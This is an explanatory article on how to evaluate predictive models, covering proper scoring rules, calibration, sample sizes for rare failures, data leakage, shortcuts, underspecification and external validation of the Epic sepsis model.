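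The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. If an event has probability p and the forecast is q, the expected score is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope with respect to q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p, so the logarithmic score is strictly proper too. It differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats confident mistakes, because, as *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) points out, it has no upper limit. If an event happens, a forecast of 1 in 100 scores 4.6, a forecast of 1 in 10,000 scores 9.2, and a forecast of zero scores infinity. The Brier score gives these three forecasts almost the same penalty, at 0.98, 0.9998 and 1.

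The choice of score can change which of two flawed forecasters ranks higher. Suppose a town has a 1 in 100 chance of flooding each year, and one forecaster always says 1 in 10,000 while another always says 3 in 100. The first does better on the Brier score because 1 in 10,000 is closer to the true chance in absolute terms. The second does better on the logarithmic score because 3 in 100 is wrong by a factor of three, while 1 in 10,000 is wrong by a factor of a hundred. More data would not change this. Waghmare and Ziegel conclude that evaluators have to choose a score that suits the use. If the town is deciding whether to build a flood wall, the logarithmic score seems the better choice.

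### Ranking and calibration over ten days

Brier illustrated the score with ten days, three of them rainy. Suppose three forecasters cover such a period:

| Forecaster | Rainy days | Dry days | Brier score | Logarithmic score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% | 0.210 | 0.611 | 0.5 |
| B | 80% | 10% | 0.019 | 0.141 | 1 |
| C | 40% | 35% | 0.194 | 0.576 | 1 |

For A, the Brier calculation is (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²)/10 = 0.21. For B it is (3 × 0.2² + 7 × 0.1²)/10 = 0.019, and for C it is (3 × 0.6² + 7 × 0.35²)/10, or about 0.194. (Brier's original formula added the penalties for "rain" and "no rain", so it gives 0.42 for A. Readers who compare old papers with new ones may need to halve the numbers.)

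The AUROC is the share of pairs, each made of one rainy day and one dry day, in which the rainy day got the higher probability, with ties counting as half. Three rainy days and seven dry days make 21 pairs. B and C get all 21 right, so each has an AUROC of 1. A gives every day the same probability, so all its pairs are ties and its AUROC is 0.5. Only the order of the probabilities matters, so dividing all of C's by ten would leave its AUROC at 1. The AUROC also doesn't depend on how common rain is, unlike the share of alarms that turn out to be correct.

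A is perfectly calibrated, because it rained on 30 per cent of the days for which A forecast a 30 per cent chance of rain, but its forecasts cannot help anyone choose a day for a picnic. C ranks the days perfectly but is badly calibrated. It rained every time C gave a 40 per cent chance and never when C gave 35 per cent.

Grouping the days by their stated probability splits the Brier score into three parts:

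Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

The calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the frequency of rain in each group. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, and measures how well the forecaster separates rainy days from dry ones. Uncertainty is the overall frequency times one minus that frequency, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and is the same for every forecaster. A has no calibration error and no resolution. B and C have the highest possible resolution, 0.21, but C's calibration error of 0.194 cancels nearly all of the benefit. *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) describes a similar split for every strictly proper score.

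The split is useful for opaque models because outsiders can often repair calibration. Somebody who had watched C for long enough could replace "40 per cent" with a figure near 100 and "35 per cent" with a figure near zero, without knowing how C makes forecasts. Relabelling cannot help A, who would need more information about the weather. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) uses a repair of this kind to compare weather models on equal terms. It turns each model's single-number forecasts into probabilities, while ensuring that a higher forecast never leads to a lower distribution of outcomes. It fits and scores the repair on the same data, so the results show how much information the forecasts contain but may overstate how well the repaired forecasts would do on new days.

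Ten days is also a very small sample. If B's probabilities were exactly right, the chance of rain on exactly those three days would be 0.8³ × 0.9⁷, or about 24 per cent, so B may be well calibrated despite the gaps. For C the chance is 0.4³ × 0.65⁷, or about 0.3 per cent, which is good reason to doubt C's probabilities even after only ten days.

Brier also reported a check of 85 actual rain forecasts, grouped into five bands by stated probability. It rained on at most half the occasions in every band, including the band for forecasts of 80 to 100 per cent. The forecasters could tell wetter periods from drier ones, but they needed to adjust the probabilities they stated.

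### Comparing with a baseline

A Brier score means little without a baseline. If 4 per cent of women develop breast cancer within five years, a program that assigns every woman a risk of 4 per cent scores 0.04 × 0.96, or about 0.038. This is close to the perfect score of 0, even though the program does not distinguish women at high risk from women at low risk.

Evaluators therefore often report a skill score:

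skill = 1 − (model's score ÷ baseline's score)

A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the baseline, and a negative value is worse than the baseline. The baseline is often the long-run frequency of the event. With A as the baseline, B has a skill of 0.91 and C has a skill of only 0.08, even though C's AUROC is 1.

A's baseline is rather demanding, because nobody could have known beforehand that exactly three days in ten would be wet. If past records had suggested 20 per cent, a baseline using that figure would have scored 0.22 and C's skill would have been 0.12. A model can therefore look better simply because its developers chose a weaker baseline.

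*Forecasting* also lists the skill score as not proper, which is surprising because it simply rescales a proper score. It is not proper because the baseline's score also depends on the outcome. Suppose a forecaster is graded on one day's skill against a baseline that gives a 10 per cent chance of rain. If the day is dry, the baseline's penalty is tiny, so dividing by it greatly magnifies the forecaster's penalty. A forecaster who believed the chance of rain was 30 per cent would get the best expected skill score by forecasting about half a per cent. Over many days, the baseline's average score barely depends on any one outcome, and the problem mostly disappears.

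### Forecasts of a quantity

Many models predict an amount, such as the height of a storm surge. A good forecast of an amount is a spread of possibilities with probabilities attached, and forecasters usually grade it with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Write F(x) for the stated probability that the amount will be at most x, and y for the amount that occurs. Then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

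where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if y is at most x and 0 otherwise. For each x, the expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the question "will it be at most x?", so the CRPS adds up Brier scores over every possible threshold. Waghmare and Ziegel give an equivalent form that is easier to work with:

CRPS = (average distance from the forecast values to y) − ½ (average distance between two values drawn from the forecast)

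Suppose a forecaster says that a surge is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3 metres, and it turns out to be 2. The three values are on average 2/3 of a metre from the outcome. Two values drawn at random from the forecast differ by 8/9 of a metre on average, and half of that is 4/9. Subtracting 4/9 from 2/3 gives a CRPS of 2/9, or about 0.22 metres. If the surge is 1 or 3 metres, the CRPS is 5/9 of a metre.

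Another forecaster says "2 metres". A single number has no spread, so its CRPS is the absolute error, which is zero if the surge is 2 metres and one metre otherwise. This forecaster scores better whenever the surge is 2 metres. But if the three heights are equally likely, the forecaster who gave them equal probability averages 0.44 metres, compared with 0.67 for the single number. The CRPS is strictly proper for any forecast with a finite average, so a forecaster gets the lowest average score in the long run by stating the real spread.

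### How many outcomes a claim needs

A score from a small sample may be mostly luck. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), on the testing of AI systems, gives an approximate formula for the number of random cases needed to estimate a small rate p to within d either way:

n ≥ (z/d)² p

To check with 95 per cent confidence that women given a predicted cancer risk of 4 per cent really have a risk between 3 and 5 per cent, researchers need about 1,500 of them, of whom around 60 would develop cancer. Reducing the margin from one percentage point to half a point takes four times as many women. Other predicted risks need separate checks.

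With 1,000 women and 52 cancers, the observed rate is 5.2 per cent, and the margin of error is about 1.4 points either way. The true rate could reasonably be from 3.8 to 6.6 per cent, so the result doesn't refute the software's prediction of 4 per cent, though it gives some reason to collect more data.

When testers see no failures in n independent trials, they can use 3/n as an approximate 95 per cent upper bound on the true failure rate. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for small p gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. At any higher rate, n trials without a failure would occur less than 5 per cent of the time.

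*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule of three to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular serious complication or who read reports of operations with no complications. A surgeon with 100 trouble-free operations can rule out a complication rate above 3 per cent, but not a rate of 2 per cent. By the same rule, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure to support a claim that a model fails less than once in 10,000 cases. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 in total.

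The bound is easy to misread as an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, warns that the rule can make a side effect nobody has seen look more common than it is, because a small trial gives a high bound whether or not the drug is dangerous.

The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Thirty thousand images from 300 patients are much weaker evidence than one image from each of 30,000 patients, because a model that is right about one image of a patient will probably be right about the next. If the hospital buys a new scanner, the bound still applies only to the old one.

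A clean run, in which no failure occurs, is weak evidence that a rare failure has become rarer, even if the same test is adequate for common failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a test in which 520 prompts try to draw harmful answers from an AI model. If none succeeds, the odds that the harm rate is 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 200 fall by a factor of about 14. The odds that it is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000 fall by only about a quarter, because a clean run was likely at either rate.

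### Failures too rare to find by testing

Some uses require failure rates too low to check by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. At that rate, the average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so someone testing a single copy would expect to wait more than a million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, the expected wait would still be 114 years.

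Butler and Finelli then considered whether engineers, who normally repair a program each time it fails, could get around the problem by extrapolating from its improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure rate had fallen from 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. They extended this trend and found that the program would meet the target after 23 repairs. But the last of those faults would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

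Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But independence is hard to show. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, presumably because programmers find the same things hard. Versions that fail together once in 10 million hours would probably not do so in a century of testing, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the failures were independent.

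Butler and Finelli found one exception, a program that receives one input a day but takes a tenth of a second to run, which could complete the necessary tests in 1.3 years. Many predictive models also run quickly, but testers must know the right answer for every input, and for a five-year cancer risk they have to wait five years or find old records.

Littlewood and Strigini independently reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They held that testing, extrapolation, redundancy and good engineering practice, even combined, often fell short by several orders of magnitude. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they stood by the argument but denied having ever set a fixed numerical limit, which many people who cited them believed they had. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but after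 enough of these tests, the main doubt is whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that marks the answers is correct.

These four engineers were writing about programs with source code that people could read, not learned models. Reading the code did not let anyone measure a one-in-a-billion failure rate, so opacity does not cause this limit. Opacity does remove some other grounds for confidence, such as a proof that the code meets its specification. Developers who claim that an opaque model fails extremely rarely therefore have less evidence to offer beyond testing, which cannot confirm the claim.

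### Cases chosen by their result

All these calculations assume that nobody chose the cases because of how they turned out. People often do, for instance when they ask how well a model predicted the worst storms. To see the effect, write an outcome y as

y = x + noise

where x is the part that a perfect forecaster could predict and the noise is the part that nobody could. Suppose both are independent and normally distributed (bell-shaped) with mean zero. For a given y, the relative probability of each x is proportional to

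exp(−x²/2var(x) − (y − x)²/2var(noise))

This is again a bell curve in x, and its average is at the peak, where −x/var(x) + (y − x)/var(noise) = 0. Solving for x gives

expected x given y = y · var(x) / (var(x) + var(noise))

If the predictable part of the outcome and the noise have equal variance, an outcome of y = 3 has a predictable part of 1.5 on average. The other 1.5 is noise, because selecting extreme outcomes favors cases where noise pushed the outcome up. Someone who examined only those cases would find that a perfect forecaster had predicted about half of what occurred, and might wrongly conclude that the forecaster could not handle extremes.

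The same formula applies when people choose a model because of its test result. Let x be how much better a model really is than the other models, and y how much better it scored. If luck varies as much as quality does, a model that scored three points above average is, on average, only one and a half points better, and its next score will probably be lower.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) shows that even an ideal average forecast falls short of extreme outcomes on average, whether or not outcomes follow a bell curve. The forecast takes in outcomes both above and below a threshold, so evaluators who keep only those above it are comparing the forecast with a group whose average must be higher. For a given forecast situation, raising the threshold makes the shortfall larger or leaves it unchanged. This matters in a dispute over whether AI models can predict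 record-breaking weather.

Scoring only the extreme cases also encourages forecasters to predict extremes too often, a problem meteorologists call the forecaster's dilemma. If we score only the three rainy days in Brier's example, a forecaster who gives a 100 per cent chance of rain every day of the year gets a perfect score, because all the false alarms fall on unscored days.

Evaluators can avoid this by scoring every case but counting only part of the range. Suppose the record temperature for a place is 40 °C. A version of the CRPS that counts only thresholds above 40 °C ignores how well a model distinguishes 20 °C from 25 °C, but it still penalises a model that gave a new record a high probability on a day that reached only 38 °C. The score remains proper because the evaluators fixed the threshold before they knew the outcome. They can also select cases by what the model predicted. On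 the days when an ideal forecaster predicted 1.5, the outcomes average 1.5, with some far above and some far below.

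## Tests on data held back from training

The easiest way to get fresh cases for testing a model is for its developers to set aside some records before training. Many published accuracy figures come from such held-out tests, and some have turned out to be far too high. Outsiders could sometimes discover this by running the model on other data, but in other cases they had to examine the records, the code or the model itself.

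### What a held-out score estimates

Testing on held-back data can estimate a model's error rate without any knowledge of how the model works. Suppose the model's true error rate on one hospital's patients is e. If the test patients are a random sample of that hospital's patients and had no influence on the model, the model errs on each of them with probability e, just as it would on a new patient. Its error rate on the test patients is therefore e on average, with a margin of error that depends on how many there are.

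Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that splitting the records at random is reasonable as long as new patients come from the same source. When new data differ from the training data (distribution shift), testers have to decide which changes to test for, because no model can cope with all of them.

Developers with few records often use cross-validation. They divide the records into, say, five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on each part. The five training sets overlap, so the five scores are not independent, and treating them as independent overstates their precision. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, checked this on 2,047 datasets and found that the usual 95 per cent intervals contained the right value only about 55 per cent of the time.

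### Leakage

Leakage occurs when the training or test data contain information that would not be available for a real prediction. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) cites a study that predicted high blood pressure from records that included whether the patient took drugs for it. Such a model can do well on held-out patients because their records also list the drugs, but it is no use for finding people with undiagnosed high blood pressure.

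Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews of errors from 17 scientific fields, which together identified 294 affected papers. They sorted the leaks into eight types under three headings:

- **The test cases influence the training.** Researchers may have no separate test set, may process the data or choose variables before splitting, or may leave copies of the same record on both sides of the split.
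- **An input gives away the outcome**, as the blood pressure drugs do.
- **The test cases do not represent the cases that the claim is about.** They may predate the training cases, come from the same patients, or leave out difficult cases such as borderline autism.

The survey's running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields at its last update in May 2024. One review of attempts to predict court decisions found problems in 156 of 171 papers. These totals do not give the rate of leakage in science as a whole, because the list includes only reviews that found errors. They also depend on what counts as leakage. A preprint of the survey, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), had a total of 329, higher than the published version, and included all 62 papers from a review of COVID-19 imaging. The later list includes only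 16 of them. Most reviewers read the papers but not the code, so they must have missed some leaks. The problem also persists. According to *scicode-lint* (2026), van de Mortel and van Wingen found in 2025 that 45 per cent of the MRI studies in one meta-analysis had procedures consistent with leakage.

Kapoor and Narayanan also reanalysed research on predicting civil war, where complex models seemed to outperform logistic regression, an older method that adds up weighted factors and converts the total into a probability. They found 12 papers that tested predictions on held-out data and shared their complete code and data. In four of these, researchers reported that complex models did better, and all four contained leaks. Three of the leaks came from how researchers filled in missing values. If they fill gaps in the training and test records together, using other variables to estimate the missing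 values, the estimates can contain information about the outcomes the model is supposed to predict. The fourth paper used inputs that were close stand-ins for civil war itself.

After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, the gap in AUROC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. The leaks had also raised the simple models' scores, but by less. Some of the other papers had too little data to rank models. One test set contained only 11 outbreaks of war, so a reported AUROC of 0.85 had an uncertainty range from 0.66 to 0.95.

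Some leaks do less damage. Roth introduced one leak at a time and measured how much the AUROC rose. Rescaling variables with averages taken from the whole dataset, a mistake that textbooks warn about, changed it by 0.005 at most. Choosing among models by their test scores raised it by 0.04 on average. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, found a similar pattern on eight datasets and also compared types of model. When a fifth of the test records also appeared in the training data, the AUROC of random forests, which average many decision trees, rose by 0.026. That of logistic regression rose by less than 0.007, presumably because it is less able to memorise individual records. But when the leak came from using test outcomes to choose variables, logistic regression gained more than random forests did. So leakage does not always inflate the scores of complex models most, though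 it did in the civil war studies.

Nobody could have found the civil war errors by reading the papers. Finding them required the code and the data, but not an understanding of how the trained models reached their predictions. A company that keeps its training data secret therefore prevents this check, even if it lets outsiders run its model as often as they like.

### Testing language models on past events

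To test whether a language model can forecast, a tester may ask it about past events as though they had not yet happened. This saves months of waiting but creates leaks of its own, which *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) catalogues.

The choice of test questions can reveal the answers, a leak that anyone can find by reading the questions. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and a tester put the question to a model in 2025. Testers use only questions they can already grade, and she would not have turned 100 until 2026, so the answer must be no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one published test set, and at least 10 per cent in another, could be answered without forecasting for reasons of this kind.

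Search tools can also leak answers to test questions. Many forecasting systems look up news articles, and testers use a search engine's date filter to exclude anything too recent. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked Google's filter on 393 questions. For 41 per cent of them, at least one page that passed the filter gave away the answer. Some pages had changed since publication, and others had links to new stories beside the old text. On 93 questions with such a page, a language model had a Brier score of 0.24 when it received only pages without leaks, about the same as always answering 50 per cent. Its score improved to 0.11 when it received pages that strongly hinted at or stated the answer. In an example from *LEAF* (2026), one article published after the forecast date raised a forecast from 0 to 92 per cent.

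Removing those pages may not be enough, because the search engine's ranking also reflects later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and excluded anything after 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology appeared prominently in the results, although few people outside the field had heard of it before the pandemic.

The model's training data may also include the outcome. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that instructing a model to ignore later events does not reliably work, because the model cannot distinguish which of its knowledge is later. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) showed that a common check for this problem is unreliable. The check compares scores on events before and after the date on which the training data end, and treats a sharp fall afterwards as a sign that the model had memorised earlier answers. Zhang and Stadie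 gave five leading models only questions whose answers became known after the models' training data ended. Four still did better on the earlier questions, as would a forecaster whose knowledge of the world was gradually going out of date.

Zhang and Stadie proved that testers cannot distinguish memorised answers from up-to-date knowledge by scores alone, however many questions they ask. Testers also need evidence such as a reliable end date for the training data, or a comparison with a similar model that cannot have seen the answers. Knowledge should go out of date gradually, so a sudden drop in performance at the end date suggests memorised answers. To test these methods, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on nearly the same documents, but only one copy's documents stated how events had turned out. The methods detected this planted leak. Among real models, they found a drop for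 GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff. They found no significant leakage in five others that would have looked suspect under the common check, though the methods could have missed small leaks.

Small leaks improve the Brier score more than one might expect. If a leak moves a forecast a fraction w of the way towards the true outcome, the error shrinks to (1 − w) times its former size. The Brier score squares the error, so it shrinks to (1 − w)² times its former size. For example, if an event happened and the forecast without the leak was 60 per cent, the score is 0.16. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 80 per cent, cuts the score by three quarters, to 0.04.

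### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the available data but has no stable link to it. Smiling may have been a shortcut in the photographs of "criminal" faces. A held-out test cannot reveal a shortcut on its own, because the feature correlates with the right answer in the test cases too.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups trained neural networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays. They often took images of infected patients from one collection and images of other people from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt a system of this kind, using 408 images of COVID-19 from journal articles and websites and about 112,000 images without it from a single American hospital. Any difference between the collections would then help the network find the right answer.

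The network did very well on held-out images from the same two collections but lost about half of its predictive performance on images from Spain. Performance also fell when the researchers trained on the Spanish images and tested on the original two collections, although the Spanish images all came from one region. Simpler models showed the same gap, so the network's complexity did not cause it.

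The test on Spanish images revealed a problem but not its cause. To find the cause, DeGrave and colleagues used software that marks the parts of an image that most influence the output. It often marked the lungs, but also the letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to show left and right. When the researchers swapped these letters between positive and negative images, the network's estimate changed more than when they swapped random patches of the same size, which confirmed that the letters mattered. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the estimated odds of COVID-19.

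Some shortcuts may still work at another hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from both sources. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a network could gain accuracy in both by detecting men. They concluded that only a minority of their network's performance came from signs of disease. That estimate is rough, but a good score at a second hospital cannot rule out shortcuts, because the same ones may work there.

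Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, examined 61 studies of COVID-19 models for chest X-rays and CT scans. (The published version, from 2021, covers 62.) They judged that none of the models was of potential clinical use. Forty-seven of the studies tested their models only on data from the same source as the training data. Another claimed to have used an outside dataset, but that dataset included the training images. Several used X-rays of children as the healthy comparison, so a model could have scored well by distinguishing children from adults.

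Opacity made the review harder. The reviewers could usually judge whether hand-designed measurements were biased, but they could not judge this in the 38 studies where the model relied on features produced by a neural network.

Later work suggests that better data can remove at least some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each detect one kind of shortcut. They could separate positive from negative images by sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection, but detected no such differences in three collections that medical professionals had put together. Hospitals could use this method before training a diagnostic model, because it examines the data rather than the model, but it detects only the shortcuts that somebody has thought to look for.

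### Models with equal scores that behave differently

In "Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google studied one of the problems Duede raises, which they call underspecification. When many possible models have equal held-out scores, the data don't determine which one the developers end up with. This problem can remain even when the test data are clean.

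They introduce the idea with a simple epidemic model that anyone can read. Each infected person infects others at a rate β and recovers at a rate γ. At first the number of cases grows roughly in proportion to

exp((β − γ)t)

so early data reveal the difference between the rates but not the rates themselves. For example, β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1 per day give the same early curve as β = 0.6 and γ = 0.4. Yet in the first case about 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak, compared with about 6 per cent in the second. Held-out data from the early weeks cannot show which is right.

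Neural networks have millions of such unsettled numbers. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting values and the order of the training images. The copies were almost equally accurate on the standard test. The researchers then ran stress tests, which use altered or unusual cases to look for a particular weakness. On pixelated images, the copies' accuracy varied more than ten times as much as on the standard test. Similarly, networks for detecting diabetic eye disease scored alike on images from the camera types in their training data but differed more on images from a new type.

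Held-out scores can still be a guide to performance under new conditions. John Miller and colleagues found in 2021 that, across many image datasets, models with higher held-out scores usually did better on shifted data. Later work found exceptions. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), Sanyal, Hu and colleagues trained more than 400 networks to recognise objects in satellite images, using data in which the region was a misleading clue to the object. When many of the training labels were wrong and the networks had memorised every label, those with the best held-out scores tended to do worst on the shifted data. When the labels were correct, or training stopped before the networks had memorised every label, those with better held-out scores again tended to do better on the shifted data.

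Testers can detect underspecification without inspecting a model's internals. They train several copies of the model and compare how the copies perform on stress tests. A hospital that buys one finished copy can run the stress tests but cannot make this comparison. In both cases, someone has to guess which conditions are important to test.

### Using one test set many times

When developers choose a model for its held-out score, that score is partly luck. If 100 useless models guess the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the best of them will typically score about 54 per cent. Roth found that trying ten random starting values and reporting the best result raised the AUROC by 0.045 on average. The effect disappeared in datasets with 5,000 cases.

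If developers fix all their models before seeing any test results, the damage grows slowly. A standard inequality says that, with probability at least 95 per cent, the test scores of k models on n cases will all be within t of their true accuracies, where

t = √(ln(40k)/2n)

For 10,000 test cases, this margin is 1.4 percentage points for one model and only 2.3 for 1,000 models. But developers usually look at one model's result before they design the next, and then the guarantee no longer applies.

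In "The reusable holdout" (2015), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed that using held-out data to choose a model's variables can inflate its measured accuracy. They generated random data with thousands of variables, so no model could truly be more than 50 per cent accurate. A simulated analyst kept the variables that seemed to predict the answer in both the training data and the held-out data. The resulting model was about 63 per cent accurate on the held-out data, even though it had never been trained on them directly.

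Their remedy puts a program between the analyst and the held-out data. When the analyst requests a score, the program compares the training score with the held-out score. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing new about the held-out cases. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out score with some random noise added. The analyst can request a great many scores before they become unreliable, provided only a limited number of requests reveal large gaps. In the experiment with random data, the program correctly reported an accuracy of about 50 per cent.

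Researchers feared that years of competition had spoiled famous test sets in the same way. For "Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues made a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. The accuracy of existing models fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking stayed nearly the same, and each point of improvement on the old test went with slightly more than a point on the new one. If the later models had improved only by fitting the old test, they should have lost much of their advantage on the new one.

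Roth cites the fall as evidence that reuse had inflated the original scores. Recht and colleagues concluded instead that the new photographs were slightly harder, which fits the stable ranking better. Logan Engstrom and colleagues supported this in 2020 by tracing most of the fall to a statistical bias in how Recht's team had selected photographs. They estimated that less than 4 points remained unexplained. In 2019, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared scores on public and hidden test data in more than 100 machine-learning competitions and found little sign of serious overfitting. The danger that Dwork and colleagues described is real, especially for small test sets, but it seems to have done less harm than leakage or shortcuts. Outsiders can check for it without examining the model's internal logic, if they can collect new cases in the same way.

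### The Fragile Families Challenge

Researchers can avoid many of these faults if an independent group keeps the test data. Matthew Salganik and colleagues organised a test of this kind and reported it in "Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration" (2020). They used a study that had followed thousands of American children, most of them born to unmarried parents in large cities around 2000. The data included nearly 13,000 variables on 4,242 families, from interviews and tests between the child's birth and age nine. The task was to predict six outcomes at age 15:

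- the child's school grades
- the child's grit, a measure of perseverance
- whether the family had been evicted
- the family's material hardship
- whether the main carer had lost a job
- whether the main carer had taken part in job training

The organisers released the age-15 outcomes for half of the families. They used another eighth for a public ranking during the competition and kept the remaining three eighths secret until the end. They received valid predictions from 160 teams, many of which used complex machine-learning methods. They scored the predictions by R², which here measures the proportion by which a model reduces squared error compared with always predicting the average outcome in the training data. The best predictions scored only about 0.2 for material hardship and school grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes.

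The organisers also fitted a simple model with four inputs. Three described the mother at the child's birth: her race or ethnicity, her education and whether she was married. The fourth was an earlier measure of the outcome, or of something close to it, from when the child was nine. For most outcomes, the best of the 160 submissions did only slightly better than this model. Teams using different methods tended to make large errors on the same families.

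For these outcomes, an opaque model therefore offered little extra accuracy to make up for being harder to check. Complex models can still help with other social data. In 2023, Germans Savcisens and colleagues trained a neural network on detailed Danish records of work, income and health, and it predicted deaths within four years better than simpler methods. They had records for millions of people, whereas the Fragile Families teams had data on a few thousand families.

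The scores also didn't show why the teams did so badly. The teams might have used poor methods, the survey might have missed something important, or the outcomes might have depended on events after the children turned nine. To find out, Ian Lundberg and colleagues, including Salganik, interviewed members of 40 of the families and published the results in 2024. They found examples of important circumstances the survey had not recorded and of later events that changed a child's outcomes.

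## Checks of deployed hospital models at new sites

External validation tests a model on data from another place, period or population. Researchers need it to learn how a model will perform at a hospital its developers never worked with, which a held-out test cannot show. They have repeatedly tested one widely used hospital model this way. It predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs and contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment can save lives, so hospitals want a warning before their doctors notice the illness.

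### The first Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, an American company whose software holds many hospitals' patient records, released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018. The model is a penalised logistic regression (the penalty keeps the weights small during training) that gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. It is simple enough that anyone with the weights could work out a score by hand, but it is proprietary, which made it opaque to outsiders.

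Epic developed its sepsis prediction model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic reported that the model's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, was 0.76 to 0.83.

Andrew Wong and colleagues reported a much lower AUROC, 0.63, at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Their study covered 38,455 hospital stays, about 7 per cent of which involved sepsis. With an alarm at scores of 6 or more, the model flagged 18 per cent of all patients but missed 67 per cent of those with sepsis. Patients whom the model flagged and doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics made up only 7 per cent of those with sepsis.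 Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's article *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

### Why the figures differed

One suspected cause is the definition of sepsis. Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used criteria closer to those of US health agencies. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used an imprecise definition, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

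The definition of sepsis can make a large difference to a model's measured performance. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested version 2 of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital encounters in and around Boston. The same scores for the same patients gave an AUROC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions they used. They also cite a test of version 1 in which Cull and colleagues identified sepsis from diagnostic codes and got an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range.

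Another suspected cause is leakage. Version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input, and doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. This is like predicting high blood pressure from the drugs that treat it. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect on 77,582 hospital stays, also in Michigan:

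| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Only those before doctors ordered tests or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% |

In the last row, where a warning would have told doctors something new, the model did no better than guessing. Leakage probably does not explain all of the last drop, because less is known about a patient early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a simple model that ignored doctors' orders and used data such as vital signs and past visits. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but by less than the Epic model's.

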